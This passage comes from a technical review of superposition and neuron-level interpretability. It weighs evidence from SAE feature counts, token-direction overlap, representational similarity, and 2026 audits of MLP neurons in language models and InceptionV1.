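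Random projections have the same limitation. The random directions are equally likely to point anywhere, so rotating the activations doesn't change the average result. More generally, no measure that depends only on the lengths of activation vectors and the angles between them can distinguish a monosemantic code from a rotated version of it.

The other two questions are whether feature directions are orthogonal and whether recoverable features outnumber dimensions. Suppose a layer of two neurons represents five independent features, each with variance 1, whose directions form a regular pentagon. Shi and colleagues note that the pentagon satisfies WWᵀ = (5/2)I, where I is the identity matrix. Because the features are independent and have variance 1, this is also the covariance matrix of the activations, so the activity has a variance of 2.5 in every direction. Two orthogonal features, each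 with variance 2.5, produce the same spectrum.

The extra features also can't show up as extra components, because a layer has at most one component per neuron. If the features in the pentagon are sparse, the difference is visible in the individual activation vectors, which mostly lie along five lines from the origin. An SAE is designed to find this pattern, which variances and covariances discard.

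### Counting effective features with a sparse autoencoder

The effective number of features, which Bereska and colleagues used in their dropout experiments, is an estimate of the answer to the third question. If latent i of an SAE accounts for a share pᵢ of the total activity of all latents over many inputs, this number is

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

and the degree of superposition is ψ = F/m. Four latents with equal shares give F = 4. If one has a share of 97% and the others 1% each, F is only 1.2. Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the number of neurons needed to represent the features without interference, so a value of ψ above 1 indicates superposition.

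They checked the measure on 100 toy models that compressed 20 features into five neurons. Values obtained through SAEs with 40 latents correlated at 0.94 with values calculated from the models' weights. They also varied the size of the SAE's dictionary for a network with 64 hidden neurons. As the dictionary grew, F levelled off if the sparsity penalty was strong enough but kept growing if it was weak, probably because the SAE split features into ever finer pieces.

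A further check used transformers that reverse or sort short sequences. These tasks use most of their features on every input, so superposition should help little. Bereska and colleagues compressed the models' activations into fewer and fewer dimensions. The feature count settled at about 12 for reversal and 10 for sorting, and further compression made the models fail instead of raising ψ above 1.

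In Pythia-70M, a small language model, the count was highest in an early MLP layer. Bereska and colleagues report this peak as 10,000 in one place and 5,600 in another. With 512 dimensions, ψ is about 20 or 11, well above 1 in either case.

A large ψ doesn't prove superposition, since the SAE's features may differ from the network's. If the SAE learns one latent for each of the sixteen objects in the eight-neuron code for coloured shapes, and the objects are equally common, F is 16 and ψ is 2. The measure can also miss superposition because it is designed to give rare and weak features little weight. If one feature in a pentagon accounts for 90% of the activity and the other four for 2.5% each, F is 1.6 and ψ is 0.8, even though the layer represents five features in two dimensions.

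Comparisons between similar networks are safer. Bereska and colleagues used them to test Elhage and colleagues' suggestion that superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to cause mistakes. An attacker could exploit the interference between features. If this interference were the main cause of vulnerability, training networks on adversarial examples should reduce superposition.

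The effect of adversarial training depended on the task and the size of the network. When networks distinguished two classes of image, the training raised the number of effective features to up to twice its original value. With ten classes, the number fell by up to 60%. Single-layer networks with eight hidden neurons lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained features even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half their features and some deep layers gained up to four times as many. In a network a quarter as wide, the deep layers gained none.

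Bereska and colleagues conclude that adversarial training leads networks with spare capacity to add defensive features and networks without it to reduce their features. This counts against the idea that robustness always comes with less superposition. However, the results are ratios to the feature count before adversarial training. A network whose ψ rose from 0.2 to 0.4 would have doubled its effective features without any superposition. Some patterns also remain unexplained, such as cases where mild adversarial training added features and stronger training removed them.

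### Overlap between token directions

When researchers know which direction represents each feature, they can measure overlap directly from the weights. A language model's last matrix, the language-model head, has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, treat each token as a feature and its row as the feature's direction. They scale every row to length 1 and average the squared inner products over all pairs of different tokens.

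The earlier bound on total overlap means this average is at least about 1/m, or 0.00098 for 50,000 tokens in 1,000 dimensions. Across OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia models with about 100 million to 70 billion weights, the average fell roughly in proportion to 1/m.

This statistic addresses the second question. Some directions must overlap when tokens outnumber dimensions, but the measurement shows that the average overlap is about as small as possible.

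An average overlap near the minimum doesn't show that each token is recoverable. Suppose the 50,000 tokens are divided equally among 1,000 orthogonal directions, with 50 tokens sharing each one. Every token then overlaps completely with 49 others and not at all with the rest, so the average is 49/49,999, again 0.00098. No decoder could distinguish the 50 tokens in a group. Telling this arrangement from one with many small overlaps requires the whole distribution of overlaps. Liu and colleagues also examined that distribution before concluding that the models use superposition. The first question doesn't arise for the head, because the head reads from the residual stream, which has no privileged basis.

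The same researchers offer a second, more indirect piece of evidence, from how a model's loss changes with width. They trained a version of Elhage and colleagues' toy model and used weight decay to control its superposition. Ordinary weight decay shrank many feature directions to almost nothing, while negative weight decay pushed every direction towards length 1. They measured superposition by the fraction of features whose directions were longer than 1/2, which is near 1 under strong superposition and near m/d when the network represents only about as many features as it has dimensions.

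The loss falls at different rates in the two regimes. With weak superposition, the loss comes from features the network leaves out. If the frequency of the ith most common feature is proportional to 1/iᵃ, with a above 1, the loss falls as 1/mᵃ⁻¹. With strong superposition, the loss comes mainly from squared overlaps, so it falls as 1/m, or faster if feature frequencies are very unequal. Liu and colleagues summarise the exponent for strong superposition as the larger of 1 and 2(a − 1).

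For tokens, a is close to 1, so weak superposition would make the loss fall very slowly with width, while strong superposition predicts an exponent of 1. Liu and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 in the four families, after allowing for a part of the loss that doesn't depend on model size. Published results for the Chinchilla models implied 0.88 ± 0.06.

These figures favour strong superposition if the toy model is a good guide to language models. But wider models usually have more layers, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the loss due to limited width from the loss due to limited processing. Shi and colleagues add that measurements of the head don't identify what determines the whole network's loss. Tokens are also a convenient choice of feature, and their directions may not overlap in the same way as those of the more abstract features in the middle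 of a model.

In toy models, researchers can count represented features without choosing a threshold for length. If sᵢ is the length of the direction for feature i, Guo and colleagues use

r = (Σᵢ sᵢ²)² / Σᵢ sᵢ⁴

If k directions have equal length and the rest have length zero, r is k. In the experiments, r exceeded the number of neurons at every width tested, so even narrow layers that ignored many features represented the others in superposition. This measure counts directions, including those whose features a decoder couldn't recover. For example, a million random directions of length 1 in a layer of ten neurons would give r = 1,000,000, although a decoder could recover hardly any of the features.

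### Similarity scores between networks

Researchers often compare two networks by giving them the same inputs and measuring how similar their activations are. One common method, representational similarity analysis, records how similar each network's activations are for every pair of inputs, then correlates the two resulting tables. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) shows that superposition can make networks with identical features look different.

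The similarity of two activation vectors in one network depends on G = WᵀW, the matrix of inner products between its feature directions. For independent features with an average of zero and equal variance, the score for networks A and B approaches

Σᵢⱼ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ Bᵢⱼ²)

where Aᵢⱼ and Bᵢⱼ are the entries of the two networks' G matrices. Another standard score, linear centred kernel alignment, has the same limit. If both networks have orthogonal directions of length 1 for the same features, both matrices are the identity and the score is 1, however the directions are rotated.

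Suppose two networks each store the same three features in two dimensions. Network A puts features 1 and 2 in opposite directions and gives feature 3 its own dimension. Network B gives feature 1 its own dimension and puts features 2 and 3 in opposite directions. The sum of matching products is 3, and each sum of squares is 5, so the score is 0.6. Two other networks with three orthogonal features each, of which they share only two, score 2/3, so they look more alike than A and B despite having fewer features in common.

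The effect can be much larger in bigger systems. If both networks use independent random directions with normally distributed entries, the expected score is about m/(m + d + 1). With 100 neurons (m) and 1,000 features (d), two networks with exactly the same features would score about 0.09. In simulations, Liu and colleagues confirmed the decline and found the same kind of reversal as in the small example, where partly matching networks outscored fully matching ones that were more compressed.

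Training SAEs on the simulated activations and comparing their latents instead restored much of the lost similarity. This suggests a possible test for superposition in real networks, where similarity should also increase when SAE latents replace raw activations if features are in superposition. A low similarity score alone doesn't establish superposition, because the networks could have different features. A high score doesn't rule it out either, because similar training could lead two networks to overlap their features in similar ways.

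Liu and colleagues tried the comparison on DINO and CLIP, two families of image models. For most pairs of models and layers, a linear regression predicted one model's activations better from the other's SAE latents than from its raw activations. They consider this consistent with superposition. However, there were twice as many latents as neurons, so the regression had more predictors, and the SAEs were trained partly to reconstruct each model's activations from the other's. Either advantage could improve the predictions without superposition. A stricter test would be to train a separate SAE on each model, as in the simulations, and compare each SAE's latents with an equal number of other nonlinear functions of the activations.

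## Classifying the code neuron by neuron in language models

To tell whether each neuron in a layer responds to only one feature, researchers have to examine neurons one at a time and decide whether everything a neuron responds to counts as one thing, because statistics of the whole layer can't show this. For years, most who examined neurons this way concluded that many neurons in trained networks are polysemantic. In several 2026 studies, researchers reached a much more favourable view of the neurons in language models, partly because they had better tools and partly because they counted differently.

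### The older evidence

The best-known polysemantic neuron is number 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. It responds strongly to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues made it famous in *Zoom In* (2020), where they also introduced the idea of superposition. They described a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into a group of dog neurons in the next layer, and concluded that the network was storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it.

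Gurnee and colleagues (2023) studied language models with sparse probing, which trains linear probes that can read only a few neurons. If a probe that reads one neuron detects a feature well, the neuron may be dedicated to that feature, but the probe doesn't show what else the neuron responds to. The researchers found clear examples of both monosemantic neurons and superposition.

Two other projects from 2023 tried to explain neurons in bulk. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron isn't a natural unit for human understanding. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron in Anthropic's small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started used GPT-4 to write short explanations of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations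 captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%.

These low figures depend on the measure as well as the neurons. Elhage and colleagues had judged about 35% of neurons in ordinary transformers to be interpretable, but they looked only at strong activations. The OpenAI measure also gives a monosemantic neuron a low score if its explanation is bad. The view that polysemanticity is widespread is still common. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) starts from this view and uses several AI agents to explain neurons that respond to multiple distinct concepts.

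### Small circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues measured how many of the 458,752 MLP neurons in the language model Llama 3.1 8B are needed to reproduce a behaviour, without judging what the neurons mean. The behaviour was subject–verb agreement, such as continuing "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" instead of "has". They measured it as the difference between the model's logits (its raw scores before they become probabilities) for the right and wrong verb forms.

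From 300 pairs of sentences that differed in the number of the subject, they estimated each neuron's influence on this score. They kept the most influential neurons as the circuit and fixed all the others at their average activations. On 40 new pairs, they then calculated

faithfulness = (circuit's score − baseline) / (full model's score − baseline)

where the baseline is the score with every neuron fixed at its average. If the full model scores 5, the baseline is 1 and the circuit scores 4.8, the faithfulness is 0.95. They also did the reverse, fixing the circuit's neurons and leaving the rest alone. If the circuit contains everything relevant, the score should then fall to the baseline.

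Circuits of about 200 neurons, counted separately at each token position, were nearly perfect on both tests and about as small as circuits made of SAE latents. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because researchers measured MLP outputs, the vectors that MLP layers add to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues instead measured the activations inside the MLP, where the nonlinearity creates a privileged basis, and this alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They closed the remaining gap with RelP, a method that estimates every neuron's influence in a single backward pass through a linear approximation of the model. The final tests used the original model rather than this approximation.

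This is good evidence against a code that spreads each feature evenly over a whole layer. A layer in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 MLP neurons. If a random rotation had spread a feature over all of them, the 200 largest weights would contain only about 11% of the squared length of the feature's direction, so a circuit of 200 neurons would miss most of the signal.

But the same neurons could take part in unrelated behaviours that the benchmark doesn't include. In the networks that Adler and colleagues trained on logical formulas, each clause used only a few neurons, but different clauses shared neurons. Small circuits are therefore compatible with a polysemantic code.

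Arora and colleagues also studied a task in which the model names the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small sets of neurons for intermediate steps, such as working out the state, and changed the model's answer by altering those neurons' activations. This shows that the model uses the neurons for the task, but again doesn't show what else they do.

### One job for each pole

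Cammarata's estimate of how many neurons are interpretable counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Many recent language models use gated neurons, whose activation is the product of two numbers:

activation = SiLU(g) × u

Both g and u are weighted sums of the neuron's inputs. The SiLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into small negative numbers. If g is 2 and u is 3, the activation is about 5.3. If u is −3 instead, the activation is about −5.3. The neuron can therefore respond strongly in both the positive and negative directions, which are called its poles.

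Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of poles do a single main job, many with minor related responses that the essay calls offshoots. About 7% do two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata reports similar results for dense and mixture-of-experts models, including some with trillions of weights.

Deciding what counts as one job is partly a matter of judgement. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with Trump. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata treats these responses as offshoots of one job, so including weaker activations tends to add related meanings without making the neuron arbitrary. Considering only strong activations in small samples, Cammarata estimates that about 97% of poles aren't arbitrary mixtures, but warns against treating any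 of these percentages as precise.

Some errors in the audit made neurons appear less monosemantic than they were. The auditing tool listed unrelated functions for the *Titanic* neuron because it used only the preceding text. In many of those cases, the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat".

A layer could use superposition even if every pole responded to only one feature. Suppose a neuron's positive pole detects French text and its negative pole detects chemical formulas. The neuron then represents two unrelated features, as in the earlier code h = f₁ − f₂, and a layer of m such neurons could store 2m features. In other neurons, the two poles may be opposite ends of one property, or only one of them may matter. Estimating the number of features therefore requires comparing the two poles of each neuron, as well as measuring the share of poles that respond to only one feature.

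The remaining 2–4% of poles could also matter. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million MLP neurons and twice as many poles, so the remainder is between 65,000 and 130,000 poles. These may not be spread evenly over the model's tasks.

### The growth of offshoots

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to recursive generalization, in which a neuron grows offshoots during training and those grow their own. One neuron detected "iy", then also "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a news article about the essay, gives an example with images. A neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers might extend to other yellow things, then round objects, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would probably call the neuron polysemantic.

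Recursive generalization differs from two other accounts of why features share neurons. Superposition groups features that seldom interfere, whether or not they have anything in common, and incidental polysemanticity groups them by chance. Under recursive generalization, each of a neuron's responses is related to an earlier one, so the full set of responses helps to explain the neuron.

If this account is right, it rules out arbitrary grouping but not superposition, because related features can also outnumber neurons. For example, 100 neurons could represent 300 features if each neuron responded to several related features and each feature had its own pattern across the neurons. The layer would then have a superposition code even though each neuron looked sensible on its own.

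There is also a risk of explaining too much, because enough small steps can link almost any two concepts. The BERT experiment showed how easily people find patterns in random directions. Watching neurons develop during training, as Cammarata did, is better than inventing the steps afterwards because it fixes their order. A stronger test would show judges a neuron early in training and ask them to pick the features it later gained from a list that included features gained by other neurons. If neurons gain features arbitrarily, the judges should do no better than chance.

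### InceptionV1 again

Cammarata also argues that the field misread its original evidence from InceptionV1. Much of that evidence came from feature visualisation, which alters an image step by step until a neuron responds as strongly as possible. He explains this process can add whiskers or fur to an image because cats and dogs are so common in the training data, even when the neuron is responding to something else.

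Cammarata's team made the visualisations follow the activations of real images more closely and looked for images that suppress each neuron. They concluded that the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. It also responds to foxes' faces, flames and the V-shaped jets of water from fireboats, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it. The neuron would then be monosemantic if the list of features includes "V shape". If the new description is right, plain V shapes without an object should activate the neuron and cat faces with a rounder outline should activate it less, which is easy to check.

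The team reached a similar conclusion about the circuit that introduced superposition. The supposed dog neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and has symmetrical sides, so a car seen from the front activates them too. Visualisations of these neurons had shown dogs because the training data contains many more dogs than cars. Later circuits then use the signal to classify both dogs and cars.

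For this circuit to be an example of superposition, something later in the network should recover "car" from the combination of dog neurons. Cammarata reports that nothing does, and knows of no other published circuit with the required structure. This removes an influential example of superposition but does not affect the toy models, where researchers know the features and can confirm that they outnumber the dimensions.

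Cammarata then trained improved versions of InceptionV1 with architectural changes that help deep layers learn, keeping the model size and training data the same. Almost none of the last layer's neurons were easily interpretable in the original, but 99–100% were in the improved versions. The original network's mixed neurons therefore weren't an unavoidable result of its size or data. When Cammarata retrained the original architecture, the deep layers were again hard to interpret, but the least interpretable neurons seemed to have developed responses to related features.

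Versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes were all broadly interpretable. In smaller networks, a neuron might detect cars in general, while in larger ones separate neurons detected particular kinds of car. This is evidence that a network short of neurons doesn't always combine unrelated features, since it can make fewer distinctions instead.

In a more extreme test, Cammarata reduced layer 3b from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. The layer has no residual stream that would let information bypass its neurons. All ten neurons were interpretable but broader than before. One detected curves and rings, replacing about ten neurons that detected curves at different angles.

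That result distinguishes the two theories less well than it first appears to. The toy model of Elhage and colleagues also merges correlated features into a single direction when it has too few dimensions, and it uses superposition mainly for rare features. Curves are common in images, and detectors for similar angles respond to many of the same curves. A more demanding test would narrow a layer whose features are rare and unrelated but all needed for the task, so that merging them would cause errors.

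### Grouping activations by function

The results of Cammarata's audits depend heavily on the meaning of the text that activates a neuron. Tigges and colleagues, who include Cammarata, instead classify a neuron's activations by their computational function. They trace which earlier neurons caused an activation and which later neurons used it, then cluster these small circuits into groups called modes. Two passages on different subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron has the same function in both.

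Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's causal effect. Others had a few modes, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

If a neuron has only one mode, its activations have similar causes and effects, which is stronger evidence that the neuron is a meaningful unit than similarity among its activating texts. But the number of modes depends on how finely the clustering divides circuits. A rare use of a neuron can also matter on the inputs where it occurs, even if it contributes little to the neuron's average effect.

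Tigges and colleagues tested which activations matter by setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the selected experts to zero on every forward pass. This raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They found that neurons had most of their influence when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

If information were spread evenly over the layer, the loss should have risen much more. A random rotation of many features would make the activations roughly normally distributed, and the largest 7.8% would then contain only about 38% of the total squared activation. The experiment therefore makes an evenly rotated code unlikely.

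Sparse activity can't distinguish a monosemantic code from superposition. A neuron that is strongly active on 7.7% of tokens could represent one feature that is present on 7.7% of them, or it could respond to ten independent features that are each present on 0.8%. If each of the ten also activated other neurons, the next layer could tell them apart. Removing weak activations could do little harm in a superposition code, because many of them may be interference. A polysemantic code can also be sparse when the layer has unused capacity, since Adler and colleagues found small overlapping sets of neurons in such layers.

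Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, which they tested in three ways:

- **Detection:** A model used the description to distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- **Simulation:** A model predicted the neuron's activation on each token where it was highly active. Replacing the missing activations with these predictions repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired after removing the neuron.
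- **Synthesis:** Using the descriptions, a model wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

These tests are stricter than reading a neuron's top examples and finding the description convincing. The simulation test is especially useful because it measures whether the description captures activity that the model depends on. However, it covers only strong activations, and an accurate description can include more than one thing. For example, "Colorado, and occasionally tornadoes" could pass all three tests. The tests show that neurons are predictable, but a polysemantic neuron with a short list of meanings can be predictable too.

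Random text is also an easy comparison for detection. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 100, and the model is right 95% of the time both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't. Among 10,000 passages, the model would correctly identify 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron but wrongly select 495 others. Only 16% of its selections would be correct, so it would be much worse at searching ordinary text than 95% accuracy suggests.

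The 2023 and 2026 results don't show how much neurons have changed, because they use different criteria. OpenAI's 1.7% figure counts only neurons for which an explanation accounted for over half of the variance, while the 2026 tests concentrate on strong activations and repaired damage. Applying the newer methods to GPT-2 would help separate the effect of better tools from that of newer models.

### What a neuron adds to the output

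An MLP neuron can respond to varied text but have the same effect each time. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out that a neuron always adds one fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. In *Part 1* (2026), they therefore judged neurons by what this vector contributes, as well as by what makes the neuron fire.

One example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires for a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds the token "John", but it would seem to have two unrelated functions if judged only by the subjects of the prompts. An automated description of when the neuron activates didn't mention the name.

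To translate vectors into concepts, they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which is a linear map. Anthropic computes it by averaging, across many positions in text, how small changes in a layer affect later processing. Some positions give very noisy estimates, which can corrupt the average.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. How much we can infer about superposition from this depends on what counts as a second concept.

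If a feature counts only when it is relevant to the current input, superposition also predicts a low figure. If a neuron represents two independent features, each present on 1% of tokens, both are present on only about 0.5% of the tokens that have either. For a neuron with ten independent features, each present on one token in a thousand, only about 0.45% of the tokens with any of these features have two or more. A shared neuron can therefore look monosemantic on almost every individual input.

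If any unrelated concept in the neuron's output vector counts, the result is more informative. A neuron's output vector doesn't change with the context, so a neuron that helps to write two unrelated concepts would add part of both every time it fires. A low figure would then be evidence against this kind of sharing, at least when both parts are strong enough for the J-lens to detect. It wouldn't be evidence against neurons like the one for "John", which respond to unrelated inputs but write one concept.

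The three ways of defining a job can give different answers for the same neuron. The "John" neuron has two jobs if a job is defined by the subject of the text, but only one if it is defined by the neuron's output. If Tigges and colleagues analysed its modes, the answer would depend on whether the two prompts reach it through different circuits and on how much weight the clustering gives that difference. Cammarata would probably count the shared name as a connection. None of these answers is wrong, but the percentages from the three studies measure different things.

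Shone and Dunlap also examined how the model recalls facts. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, so facts are distributed across neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. That would be surprising if the model stored facts in arbitrary combinations of neurons, but it is compatible with a code in which many facts share a smaller set of neurons for people, places and other concepts. Such a code is close to what Olah calls composition.

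In Shone and Dunlap's tests, selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model with neurons' output vectors worked about as well as steering it with trained methods. These tasks require some neurons to be readable and to affect behaviour, but they don't require every neuron to be monosemantic.

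### Do the results hold in other models and on other text?

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. For each model, it measured how many neurons had to stay active on each token to keep the rise in loss at 2.9%.

The share of neurons fell with size in all four families of dense models, which run all their neurons on every token. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number they needed still rose:

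| Family | Weights | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Part of the increase comes from depth, since the smallest Gemma 3 model has 18 layers and the largest has 62. The number needed per layer rose about sixfold, from roughly 780 to 4,600.

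These results show that a short list of neurons can't account for most of what a large model does on a token. They are weaker evidence about the type of code, because a larger model may recognise more features in the same text, and a monosemantic code would then also need more active neurons. The measurement doesn't show whether the 286,000 neurons represent 286,000 features, many more or many fewer.

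inneratom-ai also corrected the original figure. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts but left alone a shared expert that runs on every token. Including it raises the share kept to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same rise in loss. That is still sparse, but 12% is about half as many again as the 7.8% in the original comparison.

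The router, which chooses the experts for each token, also complicates the classification. Expert neurons look unusually selective, meaning that their strongest activations fall on only a few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens that the router has assigned to their expert. For two of the mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity therefore came from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

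The choice of text may matter too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that interpretability is most valuable when it predicts behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and proposes testing interpretability methods on gibberish, jailbreaks, tokens that cause strange behaviour, patterns the model must learn from the prompt, and documents developers emphasised in training. The post also suggests checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

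This objection is reasonable because the text used to study a neuron may not contain its second feature, and descriptions in the BERT experiment did change with the collection of text. Suppose the second feature appears once in a million tokens. A sample of 100,000 tokens would miss it about 90% of the time. A corpus of 10 billion tokens would contain it about 10,000 times, but a researcher who examined only the strongest activations might still miss it if the other feature activated the neuron more strongly. The 2026 descriptions are most likely to fail on unusual text, but the objection is not evidence that they do.

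### MLP neurons and the residual stream

The 2026 studies of language models mainly concern MLP neurons, and their results don't carry over to the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, each MLP layer has 14,336 neurons, which write to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, so their output vectors can't all be orthogonal. Even if every neuron represented one independent feature, which would make the MLP layer's code monosemantic, those features would have to overlap in the residual stream.

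Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this combination in well-trained models that are close to full capacity, and gives four reasons. Linsefors argues that the residual stream needs compression much more, that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors in MLP layers probably wouldn't be worthwhile. The fourth reason is that VPD, a method that breaks a model's weights into components, finds fewer active components in MLP layers than there are neurons.

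The first argument is persuasive for the residual stream because the architecture makes the stream narrow. The count of components is weaker evidence about MLP layers because it depends on VPD finding them all, just as a count of SAE latents depends on the SAE. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's evidence of error correction also concerns the residual stream rather than MLP layers, since it came from disturbing the residual stream.

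The number of neurons active at once affects how much interference there is in the residual stream. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/64. If 1,000 neurons write along random directions with equal strength, their combined interference with a reading along another direction is typically about 0.5 times the strength of a single neuron. With 10,000 neurons, it is about 1.6 times. Real output vectors aren't random and vary in strength, but the example shows why the absolute numbers that inneratom-ai reports matter more here than the percentages. Across the Gemma 3 models, the residual stream widens from 640 to 5,376 dimensions, but the number of neurons needed per dimension still rises from about 22 to 53.

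This overlap limits what researchers can learn from a model's weights even if its neurons are monosemantic. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, regard the neuron basis as polysemantic, but they treat the narrow residual stream as a separate problem. Components communicate through this stream, so two components that never act together on real text can have a large weight between them, which looks like a connection but plays no useful part in the model's behaviour. Anthropic researchers had already found many such weights between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The weights went unused over millions of tokens because the features were never active together. Arora and colleagues avoid many of these false connections by tracing circuits on particular inputs, but each circuit describes only the inputs they traced.
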